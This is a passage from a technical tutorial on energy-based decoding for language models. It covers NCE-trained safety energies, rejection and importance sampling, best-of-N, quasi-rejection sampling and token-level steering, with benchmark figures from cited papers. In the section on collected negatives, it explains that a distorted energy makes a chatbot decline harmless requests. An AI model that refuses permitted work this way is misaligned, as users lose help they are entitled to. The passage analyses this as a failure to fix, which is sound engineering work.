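| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 66.6 | 72.3 | 76.9 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 67.5 | 74.3 | 69.9 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 77.0 | 83.6 | 95.0 |
| ScienceQA (science) | 72.9 | 79.4 | 79.0 |

Training on GPT-4's preferences alone worked nearly as well as training on the reference solutions on most tests and better on TruthfulQA, which is useful where no reference answers exist. The training loss had a large effect. An adapter trained to predict masked words scored 61.5% on StrategyQA, below the unmodified model, while an adapter of the same size trained with the ranking loss scored 71.6%.

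Training the adapter for StrategyQA cost $3.48, compared with $153 for fine-tuning. Answering a thousand questions cost $5.37 with the adapter, $7.50 with the fine-tuned model, and $0.41 with the unmodified model. The adapter costs more to run than the unmodified model because it searches through many partial answers.

Sun and colleagues also attached the finished adapter to a different model, Mixtral-8×7B. Mixtral's average score rose by 4.5 points, but its arithmetic score rose by only 0.15. In theory, an energy function trained for one base model need not work well with another, because the best energy is a log ratio that contains the base model's probabilities. A developer who changes the base model should at least test the energy function again, and preferably retrain it with new negatives.

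### Using an existing scorer as it is

Sometimes an existing model can serve as the energy. In *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation*, Xu, Geffner and colleagues (2024) worked with a diffusion language model, which starts from fully masked text and fills in many tokens at once. It predicts these tokens independently, so they may not fit together. An energy trained with NCE to correct this problem reduced perplexity on web text from 23.83 to 21.52.

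They then tried an energy that needed no training: the log-probability of the text under the diffusion model minus its log-probability under an existing autoregressive model. This is the NCE optimum with the autoregressive model standing in for the data. It did better, at 20.49. But it also brought in the autoregressive model's weaknesses. On three of seven other collections of text, including both collections of scientific papers, the perplexity was higher than with no energy at all, while the trained energy lowered it on all seven. (The perplexities for the diffusion models are upper bounds.)

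For a safety constraint, an existing classifier can serve as the scorer, and the energy is the negative log of its probability that the response is safe. This requires no training, but any error in the classifier's probabilities carries over to the energy.

### When the positives are safe responses

When NCE uses safe responses as positives, the learned energy depends on where both the positives and the negatives come from. The formulas in the table follow from the optimum above and omit a constant for each prompt. P(safe) is the probability that a judge finds the particular response safe.

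| Positives | Negatives | Best energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe answers that people wrote | All of the base model's answers | log( p0 / human writers' probability ) |
| Base model's answers that a judge marked safe | All of the base model's answers | −log P(safe) |
| Base model's answers that a judge marked safe | Its answers that a judge marked unsafe | log( P(unsafe) / P(safe) ) |

When humans write the positive examples, the energy function penalizes everything the base model does more often than the writers do. If the writers never use bulleted lists, a bulleted list gets a high energy even if it is harmless. The target distribution then matches the human writing in every respect, although the developer only wanted outputs to be as safe as that writing.

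Using the base model's safe answers as positives avoids this. Each has probability p0 × P(safe), divided by the base model's overall rate of safe answers to the prompt. In the log ratio, p0 cancels, leaving −log P(safe) up to a constant for each prompt. This is the energy for conditioning the base model on a judge's approval.

The last row describes an ordinary safety classifier. Its energy is a log-odds, which, like a subtracted energy, keeps favoring the safer of two responses even when both are safe. The developer should therefore convert the log-odds to a probability and use −log P(safe) as the energy. If the share of unsafe answers in the training set differs from the share in the base model's output, the developer should correct the log-odds before converting them.

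In every row, the energy function learns only the differences that appear in its training examples. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the base model's answers to a prompt contains a certain kind of dangerous advice. With 128 negatives for that prompt, the chance that at least one contains the advice is about 1.3%. If none does, the energy of such advice depends on how the network generalizes from other text, so a developer concerned about rare harms has to collect negatives deliberately, for example by trying to provoke unsafe answers. *BarrierSteer* (2026) starts from labelled safe and unsafe examples and trains its safety function on the language model's internal activations. A separate weight controls how much the unsafe examples count. An unsafe example adds no penalty once it breaks a learned constraint by a set margin, so training produces a boundary between safe and unsafe, not a log ratio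 in nats.

Adding collected negatives changes the distribution of negatives. This does no harm if every added example is truly unsafe, because the energy of safe text shifts only by a constant, which cancels. But it can distort the energy of borderline text. If a judge accepts a certain kind of answer 90% of the time, its energy should be −log 0.9 ≈ 0.1 nats. If collection makes that kind of answer 100 times as common among the negatives as in the base model's output, NCE will give it an energy of about log(100 / 0.9) ≈ 4.7 nats. The target then almost never includes it, and the chatbot declines harmless requests. Weighting each of these negatives by 1/100 in the loss would restore the right energy.

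### Signs of bad training

When the energy is zero everywhere, the logistic loss for one positive and one negative is 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39. If the loss soon drops close to zero, the negatives are probably too easy, and the network can tell them apart from the positives without learning much about the positives. Deng and colleagues warn that this happens with a weak base model. Their loss treats positives and negatives symmetrically, so the network can succeed by learning whichever set is simpler, usually the machine's mistakes. A safety energy can fail in the same way if all the unsafe examples came from one older model, because the network may learn to recognize that model's phrasing.

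The loss can stop falling before training has succeeded. *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (2021) proves that, even for two simple bell curves, the gradient can become exponentially small as the distance between them grows. *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE* (2022) shows that giving the noise the same mean and covariance as the data is not enough to prevent this. Both results concern simple distributions rather than text, but they are a reason to choose negatives close to the positives.

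Length and style are common shortcuts. If most safe examples are two-sentence refusals and most unsafe ones are long sets of instructions, an energy function that only measures length will separate them well, but it will also score short dangerous answers as safe. Deng and colleagues' design ruled out the length shortcut because every continuation had 40 tokens. Where lengths vary, the developer can score two kinds of pairs. Two equally safe answers that differ in length or format should have nearly equal energies. Two answers of similar length and format should have different energies if only one is safe.

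Two checks on held-out data can show whether the trained energy is far from the optimum. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the negatives should outnumber the positives by about 2.7 to 1 among responses with an energy near 1, and by about 7.4 to 1 near 2. An energy that measures only length can still pass this check, so the check doesn't replace the paired comparisons. For the logistic loss, the average of exp(−E) over the base model's responses to a prompt should be close to 1. If it is 0.2 for some prompts and 5 for others, the network hasn't learned the constants. This doesn't affect sampling for a single prompt, but a fixed threshold will be too strict for some prompts and too lenient for others.

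Negatives can also become too easy during training, as the energy function learns to recognize them. Sun and colleagues warn that a wide gap between the positives and the system's own output leads to overfitting on "simplistic patterns", so they refresh both sets. For a safety energy, the most useful new negatives are unsafe answers that the current energy function scores as acceptable. Finding them requires a separate judge, because their energy scores don't distinguish them from safe answers.

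## Sampling whole responses and choosing among them

The simplest decoders sample complete responses from the base model as usual and use the energy only to choose among them. They need nothing from the model except these samples, so they also work through an interface that returns only text.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling keeps or discards one response at a time. Let E_min be the lowest energy that any response to the prompt can have.

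1. Sample a response y from the base model.
2. Accept it with probability exp(−β(E(x, y) − E_min)).
3. If it is rejected, go back to step 1.

Each pass through the loop returns y with probability proportional to p0(y | x) × exp(−βE(x, y)), so the output is an exact sample from the target distribution. Under a hard constraint, the procedure generates responses until one satisfies it. If the energy is −log P(safe) and β is 1, the decoder can set E_min to 0 and accept each response with probability P(safe).

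The average number of draws is one divided by the acceptance rate. For a hard constraint, as Dai and Du note, this is one divided by the base model's compliance rate. When 2% of the answers to a prompt are unsafe, the decoder needs 1.02 draws on average, and when 99% are unsafe it needs 100. Replacing the hard constraint with a penalty of 5 nats reduces the average in the 99% case to 60, because the decoder lets some unsafe answers through. Individual runs can take much longer. At a compliance rate of 1%, about one run in twenty needs 300 draws or more, so a deployed system needs a cap on draws and a fallback.

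The decoder also needs the value of E_min in advance, but raw reward models usually have no known maximum score. If a response has a lower energy than the assumed minimum, the formula gives an acceptance probability above 1, and the decoder returns that response less often than it should.

### Importance resampling

Importance resampling fixes the number of draws instead:

1. Sample N responses from the base model.
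2. Give each response the weight exp(−βE(x, y)).
3. Return one of them, with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of the weights.

Suppose four draws have energies of 0, 0, 0 and 3, and β = 1. Their weights are 1, 1, 1 and 0.0498, so the decoder picks the last one 0.0498 / 3.0498 ≈ 1.6% of the time and each of the others 32.8% of the time.

With N = 1 this is the base model, and as N grows the output distribution approaches the target. At any finite N it is generally only an approximation. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which studies the same procedure under another name, proves that

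KL(target ‖ output) ≤ log(1 + CV² / N)

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights under the base model divided by their mean. For the prompt with 2% unsafe answers and a penalty of 5, CV² is 0.02. Four draws already bring the unsafe share down to 0.018%, compared with 0.014% under the target itself. For the prompt with 99% unsafe answers, CV² is 35, and the same accuracy takes far more draws.

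Higher strengths also require many more draws. If the energies span a range of 1 and N responses are drawn, the paper's result guarantees an error of at most 0.1 nats for strengths up to log(1 + 0.4N). This limit is 2.0 with 16 draws and 6.0 with 1,000.

Deng and colleagues used this decoder in their 2020 experiments, with 10,000 draws for each output. For the human evaluations, they also restricted the base model to its ten most likely tokens at each step. This improves the individual draws but loses the guarantee, because no number of draws can produce a response that needs a token outside the top ten.

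### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N responses and returns the one with the lowest energy. In the example with energies 0, 0, 0 and 3, it never returns the last response. Best-of-N is the limit of importance resampling as the strength goes to infinity with N held fixed.

If no two responses have the same energy, the output distribution has a simple approximate form. Let F(y) be the share of the base model's responses that have a higher energy than y. For y to win, one of the N draws must be y and the other N − 1 must all be worse, which gives

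probability of returning y = N × p0(y | x) × F(y)^(N−1)

This is exact for a continuous score. Dai and Du point out that it is a target distribution, with energy −log F(y) and strength N − 1. Best-of-N therefore samples exactly from a target, but not the one the developer specified. The energy of the best-of-N target depends only on how responses rank, so a response that outscores the others by 0.01 nats gains as much as one that outscores them by 10.

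The same formula shows how far best-of-N moves from the base model. Under the base model, F is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under best-of-N its density is N × F^(N−1), and the average of log F is −1/N. The KL divergence is therefore

log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats, and for N = 1,000 it is 5.9.

Many papers treated this formula as the exact divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, the base model has two equally likely outputs. Best-of-N returns the better one with probability 1 − 2^(−N), so the divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the score has no ties and N² times the probability of the likeliest response is much smaller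 than 1, as is common for long responses. For pass/fail constraints, it can greatly overestimate the divergence. If 2% of answers are unsafe and the decoder breaks ties at random, the divergence never exceeds about 0.02 nats for any N.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the best-of-N response scores better than a single new draw from the base model at most N/(N + 1) of the time. This limit is already 94% at N = 16, so further draws can raise the win rate only slightly. They do keep lowering the energy of the chosen response, which gives the decoder more chances to exploit errors in the score. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports that picking a response at random by weight, instead of always taking the top one, reduces this problem, especially when the score is poor.

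### When acceptable text is rare

None of these decoders can return a response that the base model didn't generate. If a share c of the base model's responses comply, N draws include at least one compliant response with probability 1 − (1 − c)^N. The table shows results for the prompt on which 99% of answers are unsafe, with a penalty of 5 nats and β = 1. With these settings, the target distribution gives unsafe answers 40% of the time.

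| Draws | No safe candidate | Unsafe output, importance resampling | Unsafe output, best-of-N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 85.1% | 86.5% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 57.3% | 36.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 41.5% | 0.004% |

With 16 draws, the choice of decoder hardly matters, because usually none of the draws is good. With 1,000 draws, importance resampling comes close to the target, and best-of-N goes well past it. A developer who wants fewer unsafe answers would prefer best-of-N's result here, but it comes from a much stronger penalty than the one they specified.

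Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that estimating averages under a target distribution using samples from another distribution generally takes roughly exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. For a hard constraint, exp(KL) equals one over the compliance rate, so this prompt needs about 100 draws.

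The rule can mislead for a soft constraint. The divergence on this prompt is 2.09 nats, which suggests about 8 draws, yet the table shows that even 16 are far too few. The full theorem, which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates, also requires the log of the ratio between target and base probabilities to stay close to its average. Here the ratio takes two very different values, because safe answers are 60 times as likely under the target as under the base model and unsafe ones are 0.4 times as likely. The average of the logs doesn't reveal that safe answers make up 60% of the target but only 1% of the draws.

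Rejection sampling becomes even less efficient as responses get longer. Suppose a response has ten sentences, and each independently has a 50% chance of being acceptable. Only one response in 1,024 will be acceptable throughout, so getting one good response takes about 10,000 sentences. If the decoder could check and redraw each sentence as it went, it would need about 20. Real sentences aren't independent, and many rules apply only to the finished text, but rejection sampling still wastes computation by completing responses that go wrong in the first line.

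Deng and colleagues warn that this kind of search becomes "catastrophically inefficient" when the base model is poor. A base model that is excellent in general can still be poor on the few prompts that matter most for safety.

### Detecting the problem from the samples

The acceptance rate is the most direct warning sign. A developer can measure it for each prompt by sampling a batch of responses and counting how many pass. Small batches leave a lot of uncertainty. If none of 100 responses passes, the true acceptance rate could still be anywhere from zero to 3%.

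For importance resampling, the usual measure is the effective sample size:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size (ESS) is meant to measure how many samples from the target the weighted draws are worth. The four draws with energies 0, 0, 0 and 3 have an ESS of 3.1. If one of 16 draws is safe, with an energy of 0, and the other 15 have an energy of 5, the ESS is 1.2, which correctly shows that the decoder has almost no choice.

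But if all 16 draws are unsafe, their weights are equal and the ESS is 16, its highest possible value. On the prompt with 99% unsafe answers, this happens in 85% of batches. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace this kind of failure to several approximations in the formula's derivation that often don't hold. The result always lies between 1 and N and depends only on the relative weights, not on the samples themselves. A high ESS therefore doesn't show that a batch is safe, though a low one reliably indicates a problem.

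Chatterjee and Diaconis raise a related objection to checking convergence with a variance estimated from the same draws. The estimate is least reliable when the draws miss the rare responses with large weights, which is when the developer needs the warning.

Checking the average weight as well solves this problem, because the average estimates Z(x). If safe answers have an energy of 0, the average is close to 1 when nearly all the answers in a batch are safe, and 0.0067 for the batch of 16 unsafe answers. This check works only if the energy has an absolute level, which training with a ranking loss doesn't provide.

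### Quasi-rejection sampling

If the base model rarely complies, the decoder can draw from a different model that complies more often and correct for the difference. This second model is called the proposal. It could be the base model with a helpful prompt added, or a version fine-tuned toward the constraint. Write g(y | x) for its probabilities. The quantity that matters is now the ratio

r(y) = p0(y | x) × exp(−βE(x, y)) / g(y | x)

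Ordinary rejection sampling needs a number c that is at least as large as every ratio, and accepts a draw with probability r(y)/c. For two neural networks, such a number is usually unknown, and it may be so large that the decoder accepts almost nothing. In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) pick a c that need not meet this condition and accept with probability min(1, r(y)/c), which they call quasi-rejection sampling. A journal version, *An Approximate Sampler for Energy-Based Models with Divergence Diagnostics*, followed in 2022.

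Responses with a ratio below c keep their correct relative probabilities, and those above it are sampled too rarely. Raising c makes the output more accurate but lowers the acceptance rate. The total variation distance between the output and target distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event, is at most the target's total probability of responses with ratios above c. The decoder can estimate this bound, the distance itself and the acceptance rate from draws it has already made, so a developer can compare accuracy and acceptance rate before choosing c.

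Eikema and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, requiring every text to contain the word "Wikileaks". Only about one in 10,000 texts from the unmodified model does, so filtering its output gives exact samples but takes about 10,000 draws for each one. Proposals that started with a prompt about Wikileaks needed fewer draws, though how many fewer depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The best proposal was a model fine-tuned toward the same target with Khalifa and colleagues' method. It reached a very low error at a higher acceptance rate than filtering.

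The second test was to generate only scientists' biographies, half of them about women. In the base model's output, 1.8% of biographies were about scientists and 0.14% were about women scientists. The proposal was again a fine-tuned model.

| Sampler | Draws per output | Scientists | Women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned proposal alone | 1 | 69.0% | 27.3% |
| Quasi-rejection, fast | 10 | 99.7% | 44.8% |
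| Quasi-rejection, slow | 1,000 | 99.8% | 49.5% |

The fast setting is more useful because it nearly satisfies both rules with ten draws per sample, although its total variation distance from the target is still 0.27. The slow setting is harder to justify because ordinary rejection sampling from the base model should give exact samples with about 360 draws each. That number follows because the target makes women scientists about 360 times as common as they are in the base model's output (50% against 0.14%), the largest increase for any kind of biography.

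The method has two limitations for safety work. It needs the probability of each response under both models, which a text-only interface doesn't provide. Its error estimates also come from the proposal's samples, one million in these experiments, so they can fail to show that the proposal almost never produces some kind of acceptable response.

### Energy-Based Decoding

The methods described so far discard a rejected response completely. Energy-Based Decoding, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, keeps part of the response. It aims to get useful answers from pretrained models that have had no instruction training and tend to continue a question instead of answering it. The base model stays frozen, and a separate reward model supplies the score.

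1. Draw four responses and compute their reward scores. Subtract the mean of the four scores and divide by their standard deviation, and use the same two numbers to rescale every later score.
2. Start from the best of the four.
3. Divide the current response into 12 blocks and pick a boundary at random. Keep the text before it, and let the base model write a new ending.
4. Switch to the new version with probability min(1, exp(β × (new score − old score))), with β = 3.5.
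5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 12 attempts, then return the current response.

A better version always replaces the old one, and a worse version sometimes does. Steps 3 and 4 are a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), whose long-run distribution is the target with the rescaled reward as negative energy. The base model's probabilities don't appear in step 4 because they cancel: the target favors endings that are likely under the base model, but the base model also proposes those endings more often, by the same factor. The cancellation is exact only if the choice of boundary doesn't depend on the response. If the blocks shift when a new ending changes the response's length, it is approximate. Even with exact cancellation, twelve attempts from a favorable start may not come close to the long-run distribution.

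Wang, Chen and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks: three with checkable answers and three of open-ended writing or conversation. They compared the method with ordinary sampling and with Power Sampling, which uses MCMC to favor responses that the model itself finds likely and has no reward model. Some of the results:

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Power Sampling | Energy-Based Decoding |
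| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AlpacaEval 2.0 (instructions) | 8.8 | 29.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Math500 (mathematics) | 69.0 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 41.5 | 57.3 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, Math500 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

Energy-Based Decoding beat ordinary sampling in all 30 combinations of model and test, and matched or beat Power Sampling in all 30. A reward model with 0.6 billion parameters did about as well as one with 8 billion. Part of the gain came from better formatting. On Math500, the share of Llama-3-8B's responses with an answer in the required box rose from 3.2% to 28.5%, a much larger increase than in the share of correct answers.

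The method raised the average time per question for Qwen3-8B-Base from 12 to 128 seconds on tests with checkable answers and from 21 to 415 seconds on open-ended ones. Power Sampling took longer, at 477 and 894 seconds respectively.

The comparison omits the most obvious baseline, best-of-N with the same reward model. Generating four full responses and twelve new endings, each about half a response long, takes about as much compute as generating ten full responses, so best-of-10 would be a fair test. It might do well, since the highest accuracy in the search for good settings (81.4%) came from raising the number of initial draws to 25, the most tried, while tuning the strength or the number of attempts reached only 79.2%. Without that baseline, it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from rewriting endings and how much from picking the best of several draws.

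None of the six benchmarks measures safety. The rescaling in step 1 would also suit a safety constraint poorly, because it compares each response only with four draws from the same model and so loses the absolute level of risk.

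## Steering token by token

Decoders that score only finished responses use much of their computation on text they then discard. A decoder can instead adjust the probability of each token as it generates the text. To sample from the target distribution this way, it needs the lookahead term, which is the average of exp(−βE) over all the ways the base model might complete the text so far.

### The exact next-token rule

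Here y≤t denotes the first t tokens of a response, y<t denotes the tokens before token t, and L(y≤t) denotes the lookahead term after the first t tokens. Under a hard constraint, L(y≤t) is the probability that the response will satisfy the constraint if the base model completes it.

The target's probability for a prefix is the sum of its probabilities for all the responses that begin with that prefix. Each of these has probability p0(y | x) × exp(−βE(x, y)) / Z(x), and p0(y | x) is the probability of the prefix times the probability of the completion. Taking the prefix's probability outside the sum leaves

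q(y≤t | x) = p0(y≤t | x) × L(y≤t) / Z(x)

Dividing this by the same expression for a prefix one token shorter gives the next-token rule:

q(yt | x, y<t) = p0(yt | x, y<t) × L(y≤t) / L(y<t)

The denominator L(y<t) needs no separate calculation because it is the average of the lookahead terms for all possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The decoder can multiply each token's base probability by its lookahead term and rescale the results to sum to one. When the probabilities for each token in a response are multiplied together, the intermediate lookahead terms cancel, leaving the base model's probability of the response times exp(−βE(x, y)) / Z(x). A decoder with exact lookahead terms would therefore sample exactly from the target, with no rejections.

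### Why the lookahead term is hard to compute

Before the first token, the lookahead term is the partition function Z(x), so a method that computes the term for every prefix must also compute Z(x). The term is not much easier to compute for later prefixes. Halfway through a 40-token continuation in Deng and colleagues' setup, about 10^94 completions are still possible. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) notes that even computing the probability that a text will end in the word "love" requires a sum over every text that ends that way.

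Lin and colleagues show that no shortcut for adding up all the terms can work for every energy. They consider texts that consist of a logical formula followed by true/false values that satisfy it, with all satisfying assignments equally likely. Such a text is easy to check by substituting the values. A simplified version of their proof takes any formula F and builds a new one with an extra first variable, s. The new formula holds if s is true and F holds, or if s and all the other variables are false. If F has k solutions, the new formula has k + 1, and the correct probability that the first value is "true" is k / (k + 1). This is 0 if F has no solution and at least 0.5 otherwise. A model that always got this one probability right could therefore tell whether any formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, more training doesn't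 help, because the model's size would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for constraints, between computing the next token's probability, which can be easy, and conditioning on a property of the complete text, which remains hard.

*On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions in Energy-Based Sequence Models* (Lin and McCarthy, 2022) proves that no general algorithm can compute Z, the total weight of all strings, even when each string's weight is easy to compute. The proof takes a computer program and gives each binary string of length n a weight of (1/3)^(n+1), so the weights add up to 1. A string that records the program running until it stops gets an extra weight, say 1. Checking a record is easy, but Z is 2 if the program eventually stops and 1 if it runs forever, and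 no algorithm can decide which for every program. The paper also proves that no algorithm, even a randomized one, can reliably estimate Z to within any fixed factor for all such models.

Their proof depends on strings of unlimited length. With a maximum response length, Z is a finite sum and therefore computable in principle. A residual EBM with no negative energies avoids the problem even without a maximum, if the base model always stops eventually. Very long responses then have little probability under the base model, and the energy can't increase their weight.

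Estimating the lookahead term by sampling takes many completions in practice. Under a hard constraint, 1,000 completions of a prefix give an estimate with a standard error of at most 0.016. That is enough to tell 0.1 from 1, but not one in a million from one in a thousand. Sampling 1,000 completions for each of ten candidate tokens at each of 500 steps would take five million completions for a single response.

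### What masking gets wrong

Masking is the alternative that requires the least computation. It sets a token's probability to zero if the token would immediately break the rule, and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Suppose the first token is either A or B, and the base model chooses A 90% of the time. Only 10% of its continuations from A comply with the rule, while all of its continuations from B do.

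| | Token A | Token B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Lookahead term | 0.1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Correct probability (product divided by Z = 0.19) | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Probability under masking | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Neither token breaks the rule by itself, so masking leaves both probabilities unchanged. If masking blocks every later violation, a test that only counts violations will find nothing wrong. But responses that begin with A are 1.9 times as common as they should be, and those that begin with B are 0.19 times as common as they should be.

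The output can also be poor, because after A the decoder has to write something the base model considered unlikely. Suppose it has written "For a stronger cleaner, mix bleach with" and the mask removes "ammonia". The next most likely word may be "vinegar", which also releases toxic gas when mixed with bleach. The decoder would rarely have started the sentence this way under the exact rule.

Masking can also fail to enforce the rule when responses have a maximum length. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that must write valid JSON and keeps opening new braces. Each brace is legal because the decoder could still close it later, but the output is invalid if it reaches the length limit first. As far as Dang and colleagues know, all widely used systems for structured output have this weakness.

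### Multiplying token probabilities

Other methods combine the next-token probabilities of several language models. DExperts, from 2021, uses a small "expert" model trained on wanted text and an "anti-expert" trained on unwanted text. It multiplies the base model's probability for each token by a power of the ratio between the expert's and the anti-expert's probabilities, then rescales. Contrastive decoding compares a large model with a smaller one and favors tokens whose probability is relatively higher under the large model.

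These methods include some lookahead, since an expert that has learned to avoid insults also gives a lower probability to words that lead up to them. But rescaling at each step introduces an error. Let N(y<t) be the sum that the decoder divides by at step t. A whole response then has the probability

(product of all the models' factors) / (N at step 1 × N at step 2 × ... × N at step T)

The corresponding EBM divides every response to a prompt by the same Z(x). Here the divisor depends on the path that the response took.

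Suppose a decoder multiplies the probabilities of two models. Both give A and B a probability of 0.5 as the first token. After A, both are certain of the same ending. After B, one model gives two possible endings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the probabilities of whole responses gives A a weight of 0.25 and B a weight of 0.25 × (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.045, so 85% of responses should begin with A. Multiplying token by token gives 50%, because the products after B are rescaled to sum to 1, which removes the effect of the models' disagreement about the ending.

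Masking makes the same error with factors of 0 and 1. The same error is why ordinary low-temperature decoding missed the target in Dai and Du's example. A decoder can avoid the rescaling by searching for the response with the highest total score, but it then returns that one response rather than a sample.

### Predicting the outcome from a prefix

A more direct approach is to train a network to estimate the lookahead term. FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) treats this as a classification problem. The developer samples complete responses from the base model, labels each as acceptable or not, and trains the network to predict the label from every prefix. With enough data and capacity, the network's prediction approaches the share of the base model's completions of that prefix that are acceptable, which is the lookahead term for the energy −log P(G | x, y) at β = 1. For other energies, the developer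 can train the network to predict exp(−βE) with a squared-error loss. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) presents FUDGE as one of several ways to learn the lookahead term.

The completions have to come from the current base model, because a human writer or another model might finish the text differently.

Relative errors matter most. In the example with A and B, if the network predicts 0.2 instead of 0.1 after A, A's probability rises from 47% to 64%. If the true value is 0.001, predicting 0.002 also doubles the token's weight but adds only 0.0003 nats to the average loss, so training barely corrects the error. A predictor can therefore look accurate on test data and still steer badly when acceptable completions are rare.

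### Why scorers of complete responses misjudge prefixes

ARGS, a 2024 method, skips this training and scores each candidate token by applying an existing reward model to the unfinished text. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained the usual way can fit its data perfectly while giving any score to a prefix, because the loss compares only complete responses. In their extreme example, every prefix scores zero and the whole reward is given at the final token. A decoder that uses this model follows the base model until the last step, when it's too late to change much.

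Real networks don't usually behave this badly, because they generalize from complete texts to partial ones. But scoring a prefix as it stands still measures the wrong thing, because a half-finished warning can look like dangerous advice, and "For a stronger cleaner, mix bleach with" contains nothing dangerous yet.

Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes as well as full responses. Each prefix gets the label of the response it came from, so the beginning of a preferred response counts as better than the beginning of a rejected one. They show that the difference between two prefix scores then approaches the log-odds that a response continuing the first prefix beats one continuing the second. These odds are averaged over responses in the preference data, whereas sampling from the target distribution requires averages of exp(−βE) over the base model's completions.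 PARGS therefore doesn't sample from the target distribution either, as Rashid and colleagues acknowledge.

The table gives average rewards over 100 test prompts, measured with a separate reward model for complete responses. Most standard errors are about 0.1 to 0.3.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS (scorer trained on complete responses) | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
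| PARGS (scorer trained on prefixes) | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Training on prefixes clearly helped with summaries, where GPT-4 preferred PARGS to ARGS 73% of the time. In dialogue, the task that includes harmlessness, the difference between PARGS and ARGS was well within the margin of error. Best-of-10 did much better than either method on dialogue and general instructions, but it used more computation. With a 7-billion-parameter base model and a scorer a twentieth of its size, best-of-10 added 900% to the computation needed for generation, while PARGS added 47%.

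A later method, from *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), trains the scorer to give each prefix the reward of its best possible completion. It also scores all candidate tokens in one pass. Rashid (2026) reports in *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* that this cut the average time per summary from 19.4 to 2.99 seconds. Scoring by the best completion is reasonable when searching for a single excellent response, but it works poorly for sampling under a constraint, because a prefix scores well even if the base model would almost never write that completion. In the example, A and B each have a compliant completion, so they get the same score and A stays at 90%.

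### Estimating lookahead with rollouts

A decoder can also estimate the lookahead term without training anything, by letting the base model finish the text several times. These trial completions are rollouts. Energy-Guided Test-Time Scaling, a method that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, introduced for reasoning tasks, limits the cost by making only a few choices per response:

1. Divide the response into segments, typically four or eight.
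2. Sample several candidates for the next segment from the base model.
3. Let the base model finish each candidate a few times, and average exp(−βE) over its completions.
4. Pick one candidate with probability proportional to its average, and continue from there.

With a single segment and unlimited strength, the method becomes best-of-N. Li and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, science and programming. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks and running time relative to ordinary generation for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model.

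| Method | Accuracy | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary generation | 60.6% | 1× |
| Best-of-N | 66.3% | 5.2× |
| Rollouts from the model itself | 69.3% | 7.4× |
| Rollouts from a smaller model, with correction | 66.5% | 5.3× |
| Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 1× |

Rollouts from a smaller model save time. The decoder corrects for the difference between the two models by weighting each completion by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to it, as in importance sampling. Using the smaller model this way removed almost all of the advantage over best-of-N, perhaps because the ratios vary so much. The full method took longer than best-of-N in this table, but on the programming test it was also more accurate at comparable running times.

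The reward in these experiments was agreement with the majority of the model's own final answers, so the results provide little evidence about safety. Three rollouts per candidate gave a good balance of accuracy and compute, but three are far too few when compliance is rare. If 1% of a candidate's completions comply, there is a 97% chance that none of the three rollouts will, and a hard constraint then gives the candidate a weight of zero. Strong penalties are also a problem, because Li and colleagues' bound on the error grows exponentially with the penalty strength times the range of the energy. The bound also increases with the number of segments.

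### Sequential Monte Carlo

All of these estimates are imperfect, and a decoder that follows a single path cannot recover from an early mistake. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) tracks many partial responses, called particles, and adjusts how many copies of each it keeps as they grow. Zhao and colleagues combine SMC with learned lookahead estimates, which they call twist functions.

1. Start with N copies of the prompt.
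2. Extend each particle by one token, drawn from the base model or from another proposal distribution.
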